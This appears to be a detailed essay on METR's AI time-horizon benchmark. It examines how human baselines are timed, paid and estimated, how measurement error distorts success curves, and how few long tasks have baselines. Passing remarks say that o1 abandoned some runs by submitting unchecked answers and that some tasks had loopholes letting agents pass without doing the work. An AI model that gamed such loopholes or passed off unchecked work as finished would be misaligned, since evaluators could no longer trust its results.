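Leaving out failed attempts makes a task look too short, even when the failures have nothing to do with its difficulty. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, but a power cut stops everyone after 6 hours. Only the two fastest people have finished, and the geometric mean of their times is 2.8 hours, half the true figure of 5.7 hours for all four. Survival analysis can correct for this.

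People who leave for better-paid tasks are harder to account for, because those who quit are probably the ones who can see they have a lot of work left. Survival analysis would usually still underestimate how long the task takes, but by less than excluding these people would.

AI agents also give up. Kwa and colleagues found that in 16 of the 32 failed runs they examined by OpenAI's o1, the agent had abandoned the task prematurely, for example by submitting an answer without checking it. METR counts those runs as failures, so it's not clear that a comparison between humans and AI should ignore the times when humans give up.

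People also fail much more often on longer tasks. They failed 5% of the SWAA attempts and about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues say the success rate on the longer tasks is often below 50%. This could be because longer tasks are harder, or because a long attempt leaves more time for boredom and interruptions.

METR's reason therefore supports leaving out only some failures. Kwa and colleagues agree that the practice makes tasks look shorter and so underestimates AI models, especially on long tasks. They add that it may also underestimate how fast models are improving. In a later note, Kwa again says that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths. Neither source estimates the size of the effect across the suite.

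### Recruitment and pay

Other critics think that METR's human times are too long. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online publication Transformer from January 2026, Nathan Witkin argues that the baselines are so poor that the results are meaningless. He draws on the paper that introduced HCAST, which covers more tasks than the horizon study. By his account, METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin objects to generalising about "humans" from roughly three people per task, all from the same social circle.

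A sample like this can easily be unrepresentative, and the bias may shorten the measured times. Kwa and colleagues believe METR's contacts are more skilled than most engineers. If so, the contacts probably finish tasks sooner, which would make the horizons shorter than those based on typical engineers' times.

Witkin also thinks it was a mistake to pay baseliners by the hour, since they earned more by taking longer. METR paid $50 to $100 per hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

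Suppose a baseliner earns $80 per hour on a task that takes four hours on average. Success brings a bonus of $160, and being the fastest brings another $320. Someone with little hope of being the fastest can earn an extra $80 by stretching the work out for another hour. But if other tasks are available, that person would do better to spend the hour on a new one, which pays the same $80 and offers a chance of new bonuses.

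Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite temptation, to give up early and start something else. This would remove slow attempts from the average and make the times too short. Both incentives could have affected the same baselines, and we can't tell from the published times which had more influence. METR could find out by giving some baseliners a fixed fee for the same tasks and comparing the times.

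Witkin's main evidence that the times are inflated is METR's own data on context, namely the time baseliners spent on instructions and reminders, and the contractors who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. He argues that if a task takes a baseliner five hours and an engineer with the relevant expertise one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how well an AI can replace engineers.

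This is a good objection to using the horizon to predict how much work AI will take over from experienced staff. It's weaker as a claim about the size of the error on METR's suite, because METR designed those tasks to need little context, while the repository issues came from ordinary work. The agents also started without the maintainers' knowledge of the code, so it's reasonable to compare them with people who lacked it too, as long as readers know which people the horizon refers to.

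Witkin argues that inflated human completion times could make horizons seem to grow faster than they do. Some people had told him that the inflation would affect the horizons but not their growth rate, which would be correct if all the times were too long by the same factor. He replies that the error probably varies with task length. Very short tasks can't get much shorter, but experts might complete the long tasks in far less time than METR's baseliners did. The tasks would then span a narrower range of lengths, and horizons would have grown more slowly than METR reports.

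The context data don't clearly support this. Reading instructions takes up a larger share of short tasks, and the contractors' delay on the repository issues was about the same number of minutes whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. Both suggest that inflation is proportionally greater on short tasks, which would make METR's estimate of the growth rate too low. They are weak evidence about tasks that take many hours, so Witkin could still be right about those.

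Witkin adds that METR couldn't calculate proper confidence intervals for the human times, partly because the same people attempted several tasks, so the times aren't independent. Resampling people instead of individual attempts can account for this, but no resampling method can correct for recruiting the wrong kind of people.

METR didn't comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them. In a note responding to critics in general, Kwa accepts that METR made judgement calls about the baselines and that other conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He considers it most important that METR applied its choices consistently. He also argues that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. This answers the objection about long-run growth better than the objection about individual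 horizons, and Kwa himself calls those horizons imprecise.

### Comparing agents with people's success rates

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, but they can be used to estimate a human time horizon to compare with those of agents. Kwa and colleagues fitted the usual success curve to the baseliners' attempts and found a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They would have expected around eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. They think the measured figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. The paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, already longer than the measured human one.

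The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should nevertheless compare agents with the human baseliners, because a 50% horizon requires the same success rate at every task length, even on tasks that most people fail. The post proposes a human-relative horizon, which is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls below the baseliners' rate.

In the notation of the ordinary success curve, with h and β for the agent and h′ and β′ for people, the two curves cross at a length t where:

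log t = (β log h − β′ log h′) / (β − β′)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58 per doubling. The baseliners have a slope of 0.39 and a horizon of 98 minutes, which agrees with the 1.5 hours in METR's appendix. The two curves cross at about 269 minutes, where both succeed about 36% of the time. The baseliners do better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly.

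The formula divides by the difference between the slopes, so it becomes unstable when they are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of about 0.40, almost the same as the baseliners'. Its human-relative horizon is therefore 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post's author warns against taking the figure literally.

The author also tested what would happen if better-motivated people succeeded more often. METR's fitted curve gives baseliners a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. Raising this to 50%, and making the curve correspondingly less steep, cuts Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon to 35.9 minutes. The success rates below, calculated from the fitted curves, show why the result changes so much:

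| Task length | Baseliners | Hypothetical stronger baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 does better than METR's baseliners at all four task lengths, but it beats the stronger group only at 15 minutes. Whether it is ahead or behind at one hour and beyond depends on how often properly motivated people would succeed, which METR hasn't measured. The post also concludes that better human baselines are needed.

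Human-relative horizons, measured against the existing baselines, doubled about every 1.9 months, while 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In the post's projections, agents match people on tasks of every length in 2026 or 2027. These dates depend on the fitted curves remaining accurate for tasks far longer than any METR gave to people.

Leaving out failed attempts also distorts this comparison. If one quick person completes a task in an hour and four others give up, METR rates it as a one-hour task with a human success rate of 20%. The hard task therefore lowers the human success rate at a length where people would normally do well. Agents find such tasks hard too, so their success rate also falls, but not necessarily by the same amount. METR would need to pay people to persist with long tasks, and include the time they spent when they failed, before the point where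 the two curves cross could show where agents overtake skilled professionals.

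## Disagreement about human times and how it shifts the estimate

Some tasks have no valid baseline, so METR estimates how long they take. Estimated times are less accurate than measured ones, and both contain enough random error to change the estimated horizons of the strongest agents. One METR analysis suggests that correcting for this error would cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to under 8, although the correction is very uncertain.

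### Tasks without a valid baseline

A task may lack a baseline because METR never asked anyone to attempt it, because no baseliner chose it, or because everyone who tried it failed. A researcher then estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to Kwa and colleagues, these estimates draw on how long people took in quality-assurance runs, which didn't follow the strict rules for baselines, and on the lengths of similar tasks that baseliners have completed.

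In the 2025 paper, 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) had estimated times. For TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% (about 66 of 228 tasks). They note that METR also uses an expert's estimate when it considers the baselines invalid, for example because too few people succeeded. Excluding the 66 very short SWAA tasks, all of which METR timed people on, the share in TH1.1 is about two in five.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports an obvious mistake in the times for the contributor's own task. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

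No baseliner had completed this task. According to the contributor, METR based its time estimate mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, whom the contributor had to recruit and manage. Both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor trusts that the playtester was honest but worries that the payment scheme encouraged people to exaggerate. If others did, the estimated times for their tasks are probably too long.

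The contributor then repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found that the growth trend hardly changed. This might be because METR had corrected well for any exaggeration, or because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no agent passed them. The contributor warned that later agents might pass more of these tasks.

The length METR records for a long task matters more when the agent's horizon is close to that length. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and its success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its predicted success is 12% on a 10-hour task and 8% on an 18-hour task, so it makes little difference which length METR records. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope, the predictions are 54% and 41%.

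One of the METR paper's authors replied to the post that they would have liked baselines for every task but had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

### Time estimates on SWE-bench Verified

People can also disagree about a task's length because they have different workers in mind. For SWE-bench Verified, contractors estimated how long each issue would take a human, using four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. They had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase.

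Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as its human time. They then compared some of these times with those of METR's baseliners, who were new to the code:

| Contractors' range | Human time assigned | Baseliners' times | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 to 3 hours on both tasks | 132 minutes |

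The estimates were about right for the longer issues but about eight times too short for the easiest ones. Six issues are too few to measure this factor well, but the pattern fits METR's own repository, where newcomers needed a similar amount of extra time on every issue. Both groups may be right, since their times refer to people with different knowledge.

The choice affects weak models most, because they mainly solve easy issues. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, has a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's stronger o1 has horizons of 39 and 51 minutes respectively. (The 0.8-minute figure is especially uncertain because it is shorter than the time assigned to any issue in the benchmark.)

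Underestimating weak models' horizons also makes progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks (104 days in the first version of their paper). They think the short human times for easy issues may explain the faster growth on SWE-bench Verified.

### How large the random error is

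Even people with similar backgrounds take very different amounts of time on the same task. Barry measured this variation in a March 2026 note for METR, using tasks that more than one baseliner had completed. He assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, drawn from a log-normal distribution with the same spread for every task. He could then estimate that spread from how much people's times varied on the same task.

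He measured the error in estimated times on a different set of tasks by comparing their initial estimates with successful baselines collected later.

The standard deviation of the natural logarithm was 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimated time. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the ranges are:

- Single baseline: e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7, so 80% of baselines are within a factor of about 3 of the true length.
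- Estimated time: e^(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8, so 80% of estimates are within a factor of about 4.

A task that really takes four hours could therefore easily have an estimated time of one hour or 15 hours.

Averaging baselines from n people reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n, so with three people it is 0.45 and the 80% range is a factor of 1.8. By the same formula, an estimate provides about half as much information as one successful baseline.

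A task's true length here is the average time METR would get from a very large number of its baseliners. Comparing baseliners with each other can't reveal errors that affect all their times, such as errors from a shared lack of context or from METR's practice of leaving out failed attempts.

The 1.05 figure could be too low or too high. It comes from tasks that people eventually completed, and researchers may find it harder to estimate the length of a task that nobody has completed. But the baselines Barry used to check the estimates also contain errors, and if his calculation attributes those errors to the estimates, 1.05 is too high.

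### Why the longest recorded times are probably too long

A task with a recorded time of 16 hours may really take that long, or it may be a shorter task whose recorded time is too high. If there are fewer very long tasks than moderately long ones, the second explanation is often right. Barry therefore expects most of the longest recorded times to be too long.

The size of this effect depends on how widely the true lengths vary. Suppose they have a log-normal distribution centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of τ in natural logarithms. If the error has a standard deviation of σ and is independent of the true length, a task with a recorded time of r hours has an expected true length of:

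r^b hours, where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The expected length here is a geometric mean. For example, if τ is 1.8 (an invented value that puts 80% of tasks between 6 minutes and 10 hours), b for an estimated time is 3.24/(3.24 + 1.10), or about 0.75. A task estimated at 16 hours then has an expected length of 16^0.75, or about 8 hours. If METR had instead got the 16 hours by timing three people, b would be 0.94 and the expected length would be 13.6 hours.

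| Recorded time | Expected length if estimated | If one person was timed | If three people were timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 7.9 hours | 10.3 hours | 13.6 hours |

Short recorded times are too short on average, for the same reason that long ones are too long, but a particular task could differ a lot from the average. The task with an estimated time of 16 hours has an 80% chance of really taking between 2.5 and 25 hours.

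The result also depends on the invented spread. The expected length of that task would be about 5 hours if τ were 1.2 and about 11 hours if τ were 2.5.

METR leaves out failed attempts, which has the opposite effect on tasks that people have completed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### How the error changes the success curve

Errors in human times mix tasks of different true lengths. Among tasks recorded as one hour, some really take 20 minutes and others three hours. The agent fails some tasks recorded as short because they take longer than recorded, and passes some recorded as long because they take less time. Its success rate therefore falls more slowly with recorded time than with true time, and the fitted curve is too flat.

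A flatter curve usually gives a shorter 80% horizon. Failures on tasks recorded as short have a particularly strong effect, because the fitting method heavily penalises a near-certain prediction of success that turns out to be wrong. The logarithmic penalty for a failure is about 3.0 if the curve predicted a 95% chance of success, but about 0.7 if it predicted 50%. Recording too short a time for a long task therefore affects the 80% horizon more than recording too long a time for a short task.

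A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong agent and shortens that of a weak one. The curve pivots around the middle of the data as it flattens, so its 50% crossing moves further from the middle. A strong agent's crossing is to the right of the middle, and a weak agent's is to the left.

The invented distribution of task lengths gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. Suppose every task has an estimated time, and three agents each have a true slope of 0.6 per doubling:

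| True 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 4 hours | 6.4 hours | 48 minutes | 35 minutes |

If METR had timed three people on every task instead, the four-hour agent would have a measured 50% horizon of 4.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. METR's real suite mixes timed and estimated tasks, so the error should be in between.

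A more flexible curve doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen and Fithian allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, but they assume the recorded times are accurate. If an agent fails a task with a recorded time of one hour, their model can't distinguish between a task that is unusually hard for AI and one that really takes a person three hours.

### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

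Nobody can remove the errors from the human times without knowing the true lengths, but it is easy to add more error and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. If extra noise makes an agent's horizon longer, the noise already in the data has probably done the same. Barry applied SIMEX to METR's data as follows:

1. Start with the measured error for each task. Its variance is 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimated time. SWAA tasks are treated as having no error, since METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
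2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, as a multiple of the existing variance. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already there.
3. Make 200 copies of the data, multiplying the human times in each by random factors of that size. Refit the curve to every copy.
4. Repeat this for other values of λ, and fit the formula: new horizon / original horizon = e^(cλ). The constant c describes how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases.
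5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original horizon multiplied by e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The reduction implies a c of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average.

However, the results varied a lot between copies. When Barry added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing those changes would reduce the horizon by 0% to 60%. Barry gives the same range for the possible correction to leading models' horizons, with about 30% as a rough central figure.

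He also tried other success curves. One version gave all agents the same slope, another assumed a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, and a third used a Weibull curve, which is common in survival analysis:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with some failures on easy tasks | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
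| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

Before the correction, the four 50% horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. Afterwards, they were all within about an hour of each other. The shared-slope result probably changed least because one agent's curve can't flatten unless the others do too. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the correction, because all four results depend on the same assumptions about the noise. A fifth, more flexible method gave no corrected 50% horizon because its curves sometimes never fell to 50% after Barry added noise.

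The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. It raised 80% horizons more consistently. Barry suggests an increase of about 20%, though he can't rule out anything between 0% and 50%.

### Capping the longest tasks

Barry also tried a simpler test that needs no assumptions about the size of the noise. He reduced every human time above eight hours to eight hours and refitted the curves. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, with smaller effects on older models and on 80% horizons.

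He chose eight hours because he thinks several tasks take at least that long. In the invented example, the cap would give tasks estimated at 16 hours about the right length on average. But it would also halve the length of a task that really takes 16 hours, so some of the fall in the horizons comes from shortening tasks whose recorded times were correct.

The cap also leaves many errors in place. For example, it would not correct a recorded time of six hours for a task that takes two. The 10–15% reduction is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the total effect of noise.

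Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours after the cap. Their fitted curves predict that they would pass more than half of the eight-hour tasks, a group that includes every longer task after the cap. A few implausibly long time estimates are therefore unlikely to explain their results.

### Two kinds of error

SIMEX assumes that human times contain classical error, meaning that, on a logarithmic scale, the recorded time equals the true length plus an independent random error. Timing one randomly chosen person produces roughly this kind of error, because people vary in speed and their speed doesn't depend on the task's true length.

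Estimated times may instead contain Berkson error, in which the true length equals the recorded time plus an error that is independent of the recorded time. For example, a researcher might record eight hours for each of ten tasks that resemble a known eight-hour task. Some of the ten will take less time and others more, but they average eight hours.

With W for the logarithm of the recorded time, X for the logarithm of the true length and ε for the error, the two kinds are:

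- Classical: W = X + ε, where ε is independent of X.
- Berkson: X = W + ε, where ε is independent of W.

The difference between classical and Berkson error matters most for the longest tasks. Tasks recorded as taking 16 hours are shorter than that on average if the error is classical, but do average 16 hours if it is Berkson. Both kinds of error flatten the success curve and shorten the 80% horizon, but Berkson error leaves the 50% horizon roughly correct because errors in the two directions balance out there.

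SIMEX gives misleading results under Berkson error because the noise it adds is always classical. Zhao points out that adding this noise raises the estimate whether the original error was classical or Berkson, so the rise doesn't show which kind was present. If it was Berkson error, SIMEX corrects for an effect that the original data didn't have.

The agent with a true horizon of four hours shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that every task has an estimated time, with an error of 1.05:

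| Kind of error | True 50% horizon | Measured horizon | Horizon after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4 hours | 6.4 hours | 4 hours |
| Berkson | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |

The spread of 1.8 applies to the true lengths in the first row and to the recorded times in the second. SIMEX works perfectly in the first case but makes a correct horizon much too short in the second.

Zhao calculated a smaller over-correction, of 5.5% with the noise of a single baseline and 9.9% with the noise of an estimate. These figures are for the distance between the curves for one success and two successes, not for the horizon. Zhao uses that distance to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. The calculation also seems to assume a much wider range of task lengths than the invented example, which makes the same error matter less.

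METR's human times probably contain both kinds of error. A time from a single quality-assurance run is likely to have mostly classical error, while a time based on similar tasks may have mostly Berkson error. Tasks that have both an estimate and later baselines could help separate the two. If tasks estimated at 16 hours take people 16 hours on average, the estimates have Berkson error. If they take much less, the error is at least partly classical, or the researchers overestimate long tasks.

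In Zhao's results, the median distance between the two curves across models was 0.78 doublings of task length on the timed TH1.1 tasks and 0.98 on the estimated ones. Classical error makes this distance too large, so greater error in the estimated times could explain the higher figure. But the estimated tasks may also be of a different kind, and fewer models had enough data for that comparison. Zhao doesn't claim to know the cause.

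### Why extra noise hardly changed the 2025 results

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that adding random noise to the baseline times had little effect on the 2025 paper's results. Two months later, Barry found that noise might account for a third of Opus 4.6's horizon. The findings are compatible because they concern different models and quantities.

Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's time by its own random factor, drawn from the variation they had seen between baseliners. They did this 10,000 times and recorded how much the forecast date for a one-month horizon moved, so they were testing the growth trend rather than any particular model's horizon.

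Independent errors in human time estimates partly cancel out across many tasks. If an agent's horizon depended on 30 tasks with one baseline each, the error in their average length would typically be about 15%. That has little effect on a trend in which horizons grew 3,300-fold, from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Even the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 is only about two thirds of a doubling, or four to five months of progress at the long-run rate.

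The models in the 2025 paper were also much weaker. The best had a horizon of under two hours, and the suite had plenty of longer tasks for measuring where its success rate fell below half. Barry's own correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models from that period. Opus 4.6's horizon is much closer to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Few tasks in that range are available to constrain the estimate, so a flatter curve can produce a longer horizon.

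Kwa's test also gave estimated tasks only as much noise as timed ones, although Barry later found that estimates are less accurate. Because the random factors were independent, the test couldn't measure what would happen if the estimates for long tasks were all wrong in the same direction. Kwa mentions this concern in his note and credits his colleague Tom Cunningham, who had pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

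## How few long tasks there are, and how few have been timed

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 have a human time of eight hours or more, and METR has human baselines for just five of them. Those five are almost certainly the RE-Bench problems, whose length METR fixed in advance at eight hours. METR may therefore have no measured completion time for any long task in the suite. With so few long tasks, a different result on one or two can noticeably change a strong agent's horizon.

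### The suite by length

Without the very short SWAA tasks, TH1.1 has 162 tasks, which range from one minute to 30 hours. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks when it replaced TH1.0, but the number with human baselines fell by one:

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human baselines | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks with only an estimated time | 8 | 26 |

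Nguyen and Fithian count about 66 tasks in TH1.1 with estimated human times, including 84% of the long tasks and about 20% of the shorter ones. Estimates are less accurate than baselines, so the human times are least reliable for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest agents.

The number of long tasks is itself partly a guess, because a task that METR estimates at eight hours may take a person three. METR revised the human times for 26 existing tasks in TH1.1, and such a revision can move a task across the eight-hour threshold even though the task hasn't changed.

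### RE-Bench's fixed eight hours

RE-Bench problems have no natural end. One is to write graphics-card code that computes running totals of 100 billion numbers as fast as possible. Another is to find the best combination of size and training length for a language model, using only much smaller training runs as evidence. METR gave people eight hours on each problem and told them to get the best score they could, instead of setting a target score as it did for HCAST.

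Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench problem at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of the people pass within eight hours, so eight hours is roughly the median time to pass, counting those who would have needed longer.

HCAST task lengths exclude those people's times, so only times of eight hours or less would have counted under the HCAST method. RE-Bench problems are therefore rated longer than they would be as HCAST tasks, and an agent that passes them gets more credit.

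The pass mark may also be too high. People could use AI tools on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues say this may have raised the human scores. If so, an agent would have to do better than eight hours of unaided human work to pass.

METR doesn't list the five long tasks that have baselines, but its counts suggest they are RE-Bench problems. TH1.1 has five RE-Bench problems, all rated at eight hours. All 21 of the times that Kwa and colleagues estimated were for HCAST tasks, so they treated RE-Bench as baselined. If METR still does, the five long tasks with baselines are the RE-Bench problems, and no HCAST task of eight hours or more has a valid baseline. The counts also match for TH1.0, which had six long tasks with baselines. The 2025 paper's description of the baselines gives six RE-Bench problems, although its main text gives seven.

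Kwa and colleagues confirmed that every task, including the long ones, was possible by having someone complete it at least once. Many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their times don't count as baselines.

### Why METR has so few

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that they made the fewest tasks they could while keeping the error bars acceptable. They had spent $150,000 on baselining, not including payments to task creators or the cost of the computer systems.

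The cost of timing a task grows faster than its length, because each attempt takes longer and fewer attempts succeed. A rough calculation can use METR's pay of $50 to $100 per hour and the baseliners' fitted success curve. If METR wants three successful baselines and every attempt lasts as long as the task's rated length, the expected costs are:

| Task length | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Hours of work | Pay, without bonuses |
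|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 5.3 | 5 | $260 to $530 |
| 4 hours | 38% | 8.0 | 32 | $1,600 to $3,200 |
| 8 hours | 29% | 10.3 | 83 | $4,100 to $8,300 |
| 16 hours | 22% | 13.8 | 221 | $11,000 to $22,000 |

A 16-hour task costs about 40 times as much to time as a one-hour task. At the rate for eight-hour tasks, baselines for the 26 long tasks that lack them would cost about $110,000 to $220,000, similar to what METR spent on baselines for the original paper. The cost could be lower if people give up early, or higher because some of the tasks are longer than eight hours.

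METR's rules also made very long baselines almost impossible. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task and, according to the task contributor, mostly stopped attempts at that point. The contributor describes two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. METR would record only the attempts that finished within eight hours, so it would estimate a length of about 4 hours for both tasks, although their true geometric means are 4.8 and 38 hours.

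Only about 7% of people would finish the harder task in time. If four people tried it, there would be a 75% chance that none finished, in which case METR would have to estimate its length. A time limit can therefore make a long task look short or leave it without a baseline.

METR can't create long tasks by joining short ones. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that doesn't split easily into independent parts. A typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the worker needs to remember what they have already tried.

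The need for automatic scoring rules out a lot of other long work, because the value of something like a report or a product design usually depends on human judgement. Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing conditions or limited resources. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

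They also included very few tasks in which a single mistake ruins the attempt, partly to limit the cost of baselines. None of the tasks requires working with other people, although most projects that last for months do.

METR finds faults in some tasks after building them. For TH1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed another 53, which together make up 40% of the first suite. Most of these tasks had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The 53 changes include the 26 revised human times. If a correction changes what the task requires, METR may also need new baselines, which are especially expensive for a long task.

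Few finished tasks remain unused. The full HCAST collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that measures the horizons of models when they can't write out their reasoning. TH1.1 already uses 157 HCAST tasks, leaving at most 32. METR will have to build most of the new long tasks it adds.

Other researchers can't easily collect the missing human times either. METR keeps most tasks private so that AI developers don't train on them. The public part of HCAST that *Think Fast* used has only 11 task families, with human times of up to seven and a half hours. Outsiders could time more people on RE-Bench, which is public, but not on most of the long tasks with estimated times.

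### How more long tasks narrowed the intervals

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the number of long tasks matters. The upper limit of its 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1.0 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The new tasks did much less for weaker models, as this table of horizons and 95% intervals shows:

| Model | TH1.0 horizon in minutes | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | TH1.1 horizon in minutes | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
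|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 3.4 | 121 (74 to 201) | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.5's interval became 40% narrower. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the rise from 170 to 228 tasks would narrow an interval by only 14%, while the rise from 14 to 31 long tasks would narrow it by 33%. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval hardly changed because its horizon is only about an hour, and the suite already had many tasks shorter and longer than that.

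GPT-5's interval didn't narrow, but its estimate rose by 55%, which moved it closer to the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR attributes most of the changes in estimates to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs. The new estimates were generally within the old intervals, so changes of this size were to be expected.

The upper limit for Opus 4.5 is looser than the lower one because different tasks determine them. The suite has many tasks of up to an hour, and Opus 4.5 passes most of them, so bootstrap samples rarely include enough failures on short tasks to bring its horizon below an hour.

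The upper limit depends on the long tasks that Opus 4.5 fails. Some rounds include few of them, or several copies of the long tasks it passes. In those rounds, its success rate falls very little even on the longest tasks, so the fitted curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

A flatter curve also makes the horizon more sensitive to small changes in success rate. If an agent's success rate at its old horizon rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon becomes 1.6 times as long when the slope is 0.6 per doubling, and 2.6 times as long when the slope is 0.3. The rounds with the longest horizons therefore spread out much more than the rounds with the shortest ones.

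The limits vary because the bootstrap is random. METR has published upper limits of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes for the same TH1.0 estimate of 289 minutes. These differences are tiny compared with the width of the interval. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### How much one task can change a horizon

Suppose an agent's horizon depended only on five tasks of about the same length, and that the agent passes half of its runs on them. If it now passes every run on a task that it used to fail every time, its success rate rises by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the new horizon follows in three steps:

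1. At 70% success, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. At 50% they are zero.
2. Each doubling of task length changes the log-odds by 0.6, so the horizon moves by 0.85/0.6, or 1.4 doublings.
3. The new horizon is 2^1.4 times as long as the old one, or about 2.7 times.

An agent with a four-hour horizon would now have one of nearly 11 hours. The same change has less effect when there are more tasks:

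| Number of tasks | Change in success rate | Change in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 2.7 times as long |
| 14 | 7 points | 1.4 times as long |
| 31 | 3 points | 1.16 times as long |

The change has to affect every run on the task. If only one of its six runs changed from failure to success, the success rate across five tasks would rise by just over 3 percentage points and the horizon by about 17%.

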